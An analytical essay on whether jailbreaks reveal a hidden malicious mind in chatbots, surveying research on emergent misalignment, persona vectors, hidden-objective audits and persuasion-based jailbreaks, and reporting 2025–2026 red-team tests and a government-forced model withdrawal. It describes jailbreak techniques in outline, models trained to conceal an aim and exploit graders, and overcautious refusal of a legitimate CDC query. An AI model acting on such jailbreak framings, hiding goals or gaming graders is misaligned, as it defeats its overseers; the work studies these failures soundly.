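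Evans stressed, in a post that Futurism quoted, that the insecure-code model was not jailbroken. In the grandma exploit, Clyde gave the napalm recipe and stayed affectionate, whereas Betley's model withheld the recipe but wrote that humans should be slaves. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans later reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1, which also expressed harmful views while still refusing requests. A model can also lose its refusals without gaining harmful views. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that extra training on facts as harmless as the primary colours can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

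The experiment is better evidence for the hidden-mind frame than any of the jailbreaks, because the questions didn't ask the model to play a villain, and the researchers counted the answers and had comparison models. The fine-tuned GPT-4o does have a disposition to give malicious answers, but it is erratic. On the larger set of questions, about 6 answers in 100 were misaligned. "They're not coherent," Evans told Quanta. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found the misalignment to be broad but uneven across questions.

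Quanta illustrated its article with a mechanical shadow monster climbing out of a phone, and its introduction mentioned "AI's dark side". The headline was more careful, because "turned into" describes a change. The article also quoted Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere on the plain security problem that anyone who can keep training a released model can undo much of its alignment. In *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor labelled the study a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. That judgement is sounder than the monitor's decision to list the grandma exploit as an incident.

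### How a character can be a direction

In later studies, researchers examine the inside of the network as well as what the model writes. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers give a location on a map, several thousand activations give a location in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which some numbers rise while others fall. If activations shift in the same direction whenever text turns malicious, whatever its subject, researchers can measure malice by how far they shift.

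Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find such a direction:

1. Choose a trait, such as evil, and generate prompts that bring it out and prompts that bring out the opposite.
2. Record the activations during both sets of answers and average each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other. What the two sets have in common largely cancels out, and the remainder is the persona vector.
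4. Add the vector to the activations while the model answers something else. Researchers call this steering, and it tests whether the direction causes the trait or only accompanies it.
5. In later conversations, measure how far the activations lie along the vector.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the third step a difference in means: v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it), where h stands for the activations. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

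Anthropic's researchers tested the evil vector on two small open models. Adding it made the models write about unethical acts. The vector also became active before an answer began, so the researchers could use it to predict which system prompts would lead to malicious replies. Training on wrong answers to maths problems also made a model more evil. Steering against the vector afterwards reversed the change but made the model somewhat less capable overall. The announcement opens with Sydney and MechaHitler as examples of personality changes, although the experiments covered neither.

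A direction is much less than a mind. The researchers also worked with vectors for politeness and humour, and nobody would take those as evidence of a separate personality hidden in the model.

### The villain in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a method that doesn't require naming the trait first. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into separate features, each with its own direction, and found 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Of these, ten had the strongest control over misalignment.

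The researchers called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary internet text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples that include a wartime German pilot and a schemer from Harry Potter fan fiction. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. According to a footnote, the feature in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o responds most strongly to jailbreaks that ask for an abnormal persona, such as DAN. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers mentioned "DAN" or a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

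So the "evil twin" headlines of 2023 did have something measurable behind them, but it resembles a stock villain. Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm, satire or mocking reviews, and steering with the toxic persona produced answers in the style of a "comically evil" character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text matching the features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

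Berg and Rosenblatt were therefore right that the material was in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues add that activations in the original models could predict which questions would draw worse answers after bad training.

The claim about the mask has less support. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. If safety training were hiding a monster, this version should have revealed it. It scored 7% on the misalignment test, and its bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Those answers are alarming, and the researchers had not known about them, but they found no general hostility. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made the helpful-only and ordinary models about equally misaligned, so the effect did not depend on removing safety training.

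This test has limits. The helpful-only model had still been post-trained to answer every question, so it wasn't the raw text predictor that the shoggoth stands for. And when the researchers used rewards instead of examples to teach a smaller reasoning model to give wrong answers, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training seems to have offered some protection in that case.

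*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers another explanation. It concludes that the fine-tuning broke the controls on top of the text predictor, so the model wrote more like a random person on the internet. Repeating the fine-tuning produced a model that was chattier and stranger than GPT-4o. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed "empathy centers". When told that the user was a Muslim woman, it answered as though it were Muslim too.

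One of the original researchers replied that they had never described the model as consistently evil, and that the post had left out the most important comparison, with the models trained on secure code and on educational insecure code. The post admits that it cannot explain why training on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, also caused misalignment. Later work weakens the post's argument further. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, whereas a general breakdown would have made them less coherent.

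The damage was also easy to undo. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a powerful being trying to get out, but it also suggests that the polite Assistant isn't deeply rooted. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta that "deep down" such a model seems capable of any behaviour.

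### The Assistant among the other characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) maps where the Assistant lies among the other characters a model can play. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations for each role to get one point per role. The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at one end, close to the default Assistant, and bards, hermits and ghosts lay at the other.

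The researchers then steered models that were playing everyday professionals away from the Assistant end. Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when playing an economist, and gave its name as Alex Carter when playing a debugger. Gemma tended to play nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. The steering produced a variety of invented characters and then a literary style. If the Assistant were a mask over a single hidden self, that same self should have appeared each time.

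The friendly character, like the monster, comes from the human writing a model learns from before post-training. In versions of Gemma and Llama that had only gone through pre-training, steering towards the Assistant end brought out helpful human types such as therapists and consultants.

The position on this axis matters for jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate. They also tested a lighter remedy called activation capping, which sets a floor:

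h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the bracketed difference is −2, and the formula moves the activations up by 2. If the position is 7, nothing changes. In the best settings, capping removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without reducing scores on tests of ability. The remaining harmful answers show that distance from the Assistant does not fully explain harmful behavior. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

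Models also drifted without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept them near the Assistant persona, while emotional distress and philosophical talk about AI pulled them away. In one case, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. This supports Colin Fraser's side of the argument with Microsoft, since it shows that a plainly worded appeal can lead a chatbot astray. It also fits Kevin Roose's exchange with Sydney, in which he asked about its feelings. The user's latest message strongly predicted how close the next answer would be to the Assistant persona, whereas Microsoft had stressed the length of such sessions. The experiments used different models, so the comparison with Copilot and Bing is only an analogy.

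### Role play, evil opposites and gaps in training

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing chatbots as playing characters, so that people can use ordinary words for their behaviour without implying human qualities that the models lack. The paper also offers a subtler picture, in which the model holds many possible characters at once, with no speaker behind them. These characters are all compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows them down.

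This account predicts that changing the prompt will change the character, and that a model's statements about itself will change with the role. The São Paulo economist and the bard-to-consultant axis fit it well. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because the villain appears without being requested. A defender can answer that fine-tuning changed which character the model plays by default. That is reasonable, but it implies that a role can become a disposition. A model that is only playing a role can also still be dangerous. Glessmer (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that an agent role-playing a survival instinct could do as much harm as a threatened human.

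In *The Waluigi Effect*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to have a good trait makes the exact opposite trait easier to bring out, because rules tend to appear in text alongside people who break them, and stories with a hero often have a matching villain. The name comes from Waluigi, the crooked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo also argued that the switch from good to bad tends to be one-way, since a villain can pretend to be nice while a good character has no reason to act like a villain.

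The evidence supports a weaker version of Nardo's claim, that models learn villains as well as helpers and some kinds of training make the villains more likely to appear. The toxic persona appears to support the stronger version, but the far end of the Assistant Axis has ghosts and bards, not an evil assistant, and the helpful-only GPT-4o became misaligned without the safety training that, on Nardo's account, should have created its opposite. The quick recovery after 120 examples also counts against a one-way switch, though only indirectly, because Nardo was writing about a change within a conversation and OpenAI reversed the misalignment with more training.

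*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains jailbreaks by proposing two ways safety training can fail, neither of which involves a character inside the model. In the first, competing objectives, a model's safety goals conflict with its capabilities, such as following instructions. In the second, mismatched generalization, safety training does not extend to an area where the model is capable.

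If they are right, some jailbreaks should work without a persona, and some do. Science News Explores describes one that spells out a word in pictures made of keyboard characters, a format that safety training may not have covered. It also describes AutoDAN, a program that builds readable jailbreaks by choosing words likely to make a chatbot begin its answer agreeably, so that complying competes with refusing. The article compares safeguards to a dam with hidden holes, which fits Wei's account much better than the beast in its illustration does. But Wei's account addresses why refusals fail, so it does little to explain Betley's model, which refused the napalm request and gave vicious answers to innocent questions.

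The three accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gaps in training explain the picture-writing trick, role play explains most of DAN, and a shift in the default character explains emergent misalignment.

### Hidden things that were real

Some research has tested whether a well-behaved model might be concealing something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an Anthropic team led by Samuel Marks trained a model to pursue a secret aim. The model was to give whatever answers would score well with the models that grade chatbots during training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it would spoil the dish. The team also trained the model not to reveal any of this.

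Four groups of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. The team did find that the model would reveal more when prompted to write the user's side of a conversation, because the training in secrecy had applied to the Assistant.

This is the strongest support for the idea behind the hidden-mind frame. A model can have a disposition that its ordinary answers do not show. OpenAI's work also supports this, because the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. However, Marks's team had planted the aim and knew what a correct answer would be. A reporter with a striking transcript is closer to the position of the fourth group.

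The other case concerns a released product, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce long passages of a document about its intended character and values. He sampled the text repeatedly and found that the wording was mostly the same each time. In early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, but noted that such extractions are not always completely accurate. People at Anthropic had nicknamed it the "soul doc". The name has since spread, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, on how developers train character into a model, has "soul documents" in its title next to constitutions.

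Like Sydney's rules, this was a genuine leak, but Claude had learned the text in training rather than reading it in a system prompt. Calling it a "soul" is still an overstatement, because the document records what Anthropic hoped Claude would be like. Only tests of behaviour can show how far the training worked.

### Reports of experience

Berg and Rosenblatt followed up in October 2025 with *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, a study of consciousness claims written with Diogo de Lucena. They prompted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep attending to their own processing, then asked them about experience. The models reported having experiences far more often than after control prompts, and models from different companies described them in similar ways.

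When researchers steered a Llama model by turning down features linked to role play and deception, it reported being conscious more often, and turning those features up made the reports rarer. If the reports were role play, the opposite should have happened. The researchers did not present this as proof of consciousness, but it raises the possibility that models' usual denials of consciousness are role play.

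There are good reasons to doubt these accounts. Lu and colleagues found that demanding a model describe its inner experience can pull it away from the Assistant persona, so the prompts may produce a different character rather than candid answers. The feature names are also researchers' interpretations. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to disclaimers and evasions in general, and turning it down could remove a trained denial without making the remaining text true. The denials are poor evidence too, because companies train models in how to talk about themselves.

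The self-reports from Betley's models are credible because researchers could compare them with the models' behaviour. The model that described itself as bold did choose gambles, and the one that gave its code 15 out of 100 did write insecure code. Nobody yet has an agreed measurement for checking a model's report of experience.

### How far the evidence reaches

On the four-item list of what a jailbroken answer might reveal, the research grades as follows.

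| Possible evidence of | Best case | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Villain features matched to web text | Strong |
| Hidden instructions | Claude's training document | Strong, since Anthropic confirmed it |
| A disposition | The insecure-code models and the audited model | Strong, but researchers had trained those models in ways that produced it |
| A lasting attitude | The op-ed's hostile answers, and reports of experience | Weak |

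The best evidence of a disposition in released models is the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, a tendency to leave the Assistant character but not for any particular replacement. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction for policymakers, warns that troubling behaviour in stress tests does not mean that deployed models have malicious objectives. Speaking to Scientific American about a 2026 incident, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called an AI agent "rogue" because it had gone far beyond its task, not because it had developed malicious goals.

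"The Monster Inside ChatGPT" is accurate only if the unaltered model has a lasting hostile attitude. Showing this would require hostile answers from the ordinary GPT-4o, across different characters, that villainous training examples don't explain. In Betley's comparison, the ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave a hostile answer.

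## Newsrooms and security firms that test the safeguards (2025–2026)

Reporters who tried DAN in 2023 typically made a few requests and printed the most striking replies. In October 2025 NBC News made hundreds of attempts with one jailbreak and published success rates. Security firms released similar figures, often through news outlets, while AI companies and public bodies began to treat jailbreaks much like software bugs. The coverage was mostly about failed safeguards, but the testers often described the models in psychological terms.

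### NBC's test of OpenAI's models

In NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), reporters asked a model a harmless question, added the jailbreak, and then asked something it would normally refuse, such as how to make a poison or defraud a bank. The jailbreak worked on OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which were available in ChatGPT, and on its open models oss-20b and oss-120b. It failed on GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time.

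| Model | Attempts | Jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b together | 250 | 243 times (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | Not given | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | Not given | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | Never |

NBC wrote that the first four models "consistently agreed" to help, which overstates the result for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini mattered because ChatGPT switched people to it once they reached a usage limit, which for free users was ten messages in five hours. GPT-5's perfect record doesn't rule out occasional failures, because a model that complied 5% of the time would still refuse 20 independent requests in a row about 36% of the time.

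The reporters also tried the jailbreak on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, which all refused to give weapons instructions. This result covers only one jailbreak, and a different one might have reversed the ranking.

NBC withheld the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several models. NBC had sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that requests for help with mass harm break its rules, that it may ban people who keep making them, and that it constantly refines its models. In the article, Sarah Meyers West of the AI Now Institute called for thorough testing before release, and Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI called for an independent regulator. The article treats the jailbreak as a security flaw and places most of the blame on companies that check their own work.

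Others retold NBC's report less carefully. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) made the models sound like the culprits. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, NBC used a publicly documented prompt, but NBC had written only that thousands of jailbreaks were public. Software also classified the incident under "malicious actors" and listed AI as the main cause, although the people attacking the models were journalists.

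### What a success rate leaves out

NBC counted an attempt as a success if the model gave clear instructions, whether or not they would work. It asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a whole. Batalis added that scientific papers describe their methods in detail and that a Google search would find the same information. Ten answers from one model is a small sample, but nobody had published a similar review of Clyde's napalm recipe.

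Seth Donoughe of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio told NBC that an expert with infinite patience is still more useful than no expert. Researchers call the ability that a model adds "uplift", and measuring it requires a comparison group. NBC described one such study, commissioned by Anthropic, in which two groups of eight to ten people without relevant experience had two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude Opus 4. Neither group produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties, but the group with Claude did somewhat better.

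Companies use the same distinction in their defence. When the New York Times reported in April 2026 on dangerous biological advice from chatbots, OpenAI replied that one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The scientist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic, was more worried because chatbots can combine scientific guidance with strategic planning.

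NBC also gave no figure for how often the models answered the same questions without the jailbreak. That figure matters because chatbots don't always refuse harmful requests. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests it had run with CNN on ten chatbots. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of them helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. A jailbreak may therefore contribute less to a harmful answer than a news story suggests.

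In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal provided some evidence of what real users do, which staged tests can't show. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which it was not legally required to do. The Decoder considered it an open question whether chatbots create a new risk or only make public information easier to find.

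A test of harmful requests also doesn't measure the harm of refusing too much, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the Journal's story, reports that Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen" from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention while the agency was tracing an outbreak on a cruise ship.

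### Cisco's 15 models and a misplaced 88%

Cisco, which makes network equipment and also sells AI security products, published a much larger test in May 2026. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also ran multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on six of the models.

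| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failures in the multi-turn test, so the result depends on settings that a customer may never see. Nova 2 Lite did better in the multi-turn test than with single prompts. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between the columns isn't due only to the length of the conversation.

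Cisco calculated its margins of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. For Claude's single prompts, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points either way. The margins for the longer attacks are probably too narrow, because the formula is meant for independent attempts and the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations.

Conley and Chang warn against reading their figures as a rate of real-world harm. They tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and they chose some prompts because those were hard for models to resist. The requests were for profanity and hate speech as well as violence.

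Press coverage left out some of these limits. The Journal's July story included a Cisco test in which researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Constantin (2026) followed the headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* with "Attack success rates hit 88%." That number matches Cisco's May result for Grok, which was not one of the three chatbots, and the May result covered requests of every kind. The July result shows that someone could get past each chatbot's safeguards, which is worrying enough, but it doesn't show how likely an attempt is to succeed.

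### Images of the model's "own volition"

Mindgard, a British firm, sells red-teaming, which means attacking AI systems to find weaknesses so their makers can fix them. In June 2026 the BBC reported that the firm had made a small change to a popular joke prompt and got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and gory pictures, including one of a dead young woman covered in blood. Mindgard had told OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers said further small changes still produced disturbing images.

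The BBC's story was about security, and TechCentral.ie used the software term "vulnerability" in its headline, *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). But Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, stressed that the prompt had not specified a subject and that the AI had produced the images of "its own volition". His wording is close to the hidden-mind frame because it suggests that ChatGPT itself chose gore.

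When a prompt requests a picture without naming a subject, the model has to supply one, and its training data and the rest of the prompt affect which subject it is likely to produce. Jim Nightingale, who found the problem, attributed the pictures to training data. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation expert not involved in the research, told the BBC that models "do not understand intent". The report did not include how many attempts produced harmless pictures, which would be needed to show even a tendency.

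The BBC, like NBC, withheld the prompt. This was responsible, but it meant readers could not check how much of the horrific content the wording had encouraged. Anyone could compare the DAN character with its instructions, whereas here readers had to rely on the tester, which sold security testing, to say whether the prompt was designed to produce such content.

Mindgard's commercial interest affects which results get publicity and which remedies readers hear about, but it doesn't make the findings false, and OpenAI has an interest in playing them down. eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models* drew its remedies from Cisco's May report. They were red-teaming, monitoring and external guardrails, all of which security companies sell. Reporters can reduce the problem by repeating the tests themselves. heise online's *New LLM jailbreak* reports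 that the psychologist Luke Bölling circumvented the safeguards of several models and that the newsroom did the same in two cases.

### Jailbreaks as software bugs

Security researchers routinely report software flaws to the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Mindgard did this for an earlier ChatGPT problem that involved sexualised images of real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) lists discovery on 1 January, disclosure to OpenAI on 28 January and publication on 19 February.

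The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had already given jailbreaks the same kind of reference numbers as other vulnerabilities. Its first note on a jailbreak, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), records that in CERT/CC's own tests, ChatGPT removed the forbidden prompt and displayed a notice that it broke the rules, then answered it anyway. The note lists the problem as mitigated.

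In April 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on chatbots from eight companies. These included Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's chatbot. Models from those four chatbots' makers later resisted NBC's prompt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note's vendor table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected", but its description names DeepSeek among the affected services.

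OpenAI launched a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, in April 2023, days after Bloomberg reported that its president was considering payments for weak spots. The scheme excluded jailbreaks, with OpenAI saying that problems with a model's safety are not separate bugs that a company can fix directly. Anthropic began paying in 2024 for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a whole list of questions and are easier to judge than a single bad answer. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that could get past its biological safeguards on a set of ten questions. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks by severity.

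OpenAI's original objection still has some merit. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing particular lines of code, but a model's refusals depend on billions of numbers set in training, so there may be no single line to patch. The company can retrain the model or add a classifier, but a slightly different prompt may still work, as it did with Mindgard's pictures. One jailbreak also worked on eight separately built products, which suggests a weakness in how companies make chatbots in general.

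A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that fails once may work on a later attempt. If it works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts, a user who tries once has a 5% chance of getting past it, but an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

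This makes both repairs and news reports hard to check. Mindgard found that its image jailbreak also worked on Grok, but an Axios reporter could not reproduce it (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard replied that the jailbreak eventually works if people keep trying, which is plausible but hard to disprove without a stated number of attempts.

### Persuasion, gaslighting and spite

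Heise online described Bölling's jailbreaks as gaslighting, which means deliberately making people doubt their own judgement. The word would also fit the Mindgard test in which flattery and induced doubt got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write instructions for an explosive. The title of Mindgard's account, *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, attributes eagerness to Claude. The account says disrespect had turned Claude "vindictive", spiteful and increasingly paranoid in earlier conversations, and it mentions Claude's "delusions of self-preservation". The tester also wrote of a "facsimile of self-respect", so the language was partly figurative.

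Corporate security guidance has the same mixture. Cisco's *Shields up* (2026) explains that a language model does not "know" whether anyone is observing it, but soon afterwards describes a shift towards "self-aware reasoning".

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people would also work on GPT-4o mini. The principles came from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers, and included authority, scarcity and unity (a sense of shared identity). The researchers asked the model to insult the user and to explain how to make a restricted drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse.

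For each principle and request, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt. In the authority test, for example, the persuasive prompt included a claim that a famous AI developer had promised the model's help, and the control attributed the promise to somebody who knew nothing about AI, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs. Seven principles, two requests and two versions made 28 combinations, and the team ran each one 1,000 times.

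| Request | Control prompts | Persuasive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Insult the user | 28.1% complied | 67.4% complied |
| Explain how to make a drug | 38.5% complied | 76.5% complied |

These rates come from Schneier's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, which adds that the control prompts matched the persuasive ones in length, tone and context. The controls make this study better evidence of a prompt's effect than NBC's test, though the study covered only one small model. They also show that the model often complied without any persuasion.

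A 2026 follow-up tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations. Penn Today reports that in one comparison, Claude complied with a request about making a steroid 66% of the time when the prompt presented it as coming from a relative, up from 6% for a stranger. The average effect may be smaller.

Wharton called the 2025 results a window into the "parahuman psychology" of language models, in a summary that *AI News You Can Use* (2025) reposted. The term is defensible if it means only that models respond to some of the same cues as people. The principles predicted which wording would raise compliance, and the compliance counts could have proved them wrong.

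The experiment didn't establish why the wording worked. One scarcity prompt said that the model had only 60 seconds to help. Mentioning a deadline doesn't reduce the time a model has, whereas a deadline can make a person anxious or leave them too little time to think. A more likely explanation is that people in the training data often comply after an appeal to urgency, expertise or family, and the model continues the pattern. The experiment didn't test that explanation against others, such as post-training that rewards agreeable answers.

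Mindgard's description of Claude is weaker still, because "vindictive" describes the tone of replies the tester had already seen. To test whether disrespect brings out this tone, researchers could use the Wharton method, running matched rude and polite prompts a thousand times each, and have people rate the replies without knowing which kind of prompt produced them. A large difference would show that Claude responds to rudeness with hostile text, but not that it holds a grudge.

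## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline (2026)

NBC's and Mindgard's tests led at most to new safeguards. But in June 2026, a test by researchers at Amazon led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. People then argued publicly about how dangerous the jailbreak was, though very few of them had read the researchers' report.

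### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into attacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers blocked risky cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At the launch, Anthropic claimed that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to ITPro.

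Claims of jailbreaks began almost at once. Pliny, the jailbreaker behind the "Godmode" version of GPT-4o, announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model past its refusals without defeating the separate classifiers, and had obtained only public information, some of it not from Fable 5. But trained refusals are a safeguard too, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic was really arguing that this one did little harm.

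The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a more worrying result. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, as writing on launch day that the institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within hours, the team got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps using software tools.

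The Amazon report had much larger consequences. The table gives the main events, in US Eastern time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
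| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models go offline |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

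The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute and recorded the last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m.

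The Decoder reported that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order, which would mean Anthropic missed a legal deadline by about three hours. But Axios and Fortune both report that the ultimatum came before the order.

### The dispute over severity

Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws when the Amazon researchers asked it directly, but it identified them when the researchers presented the work as routine repair.

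Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, described the flaws as few, minor and already known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. The first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

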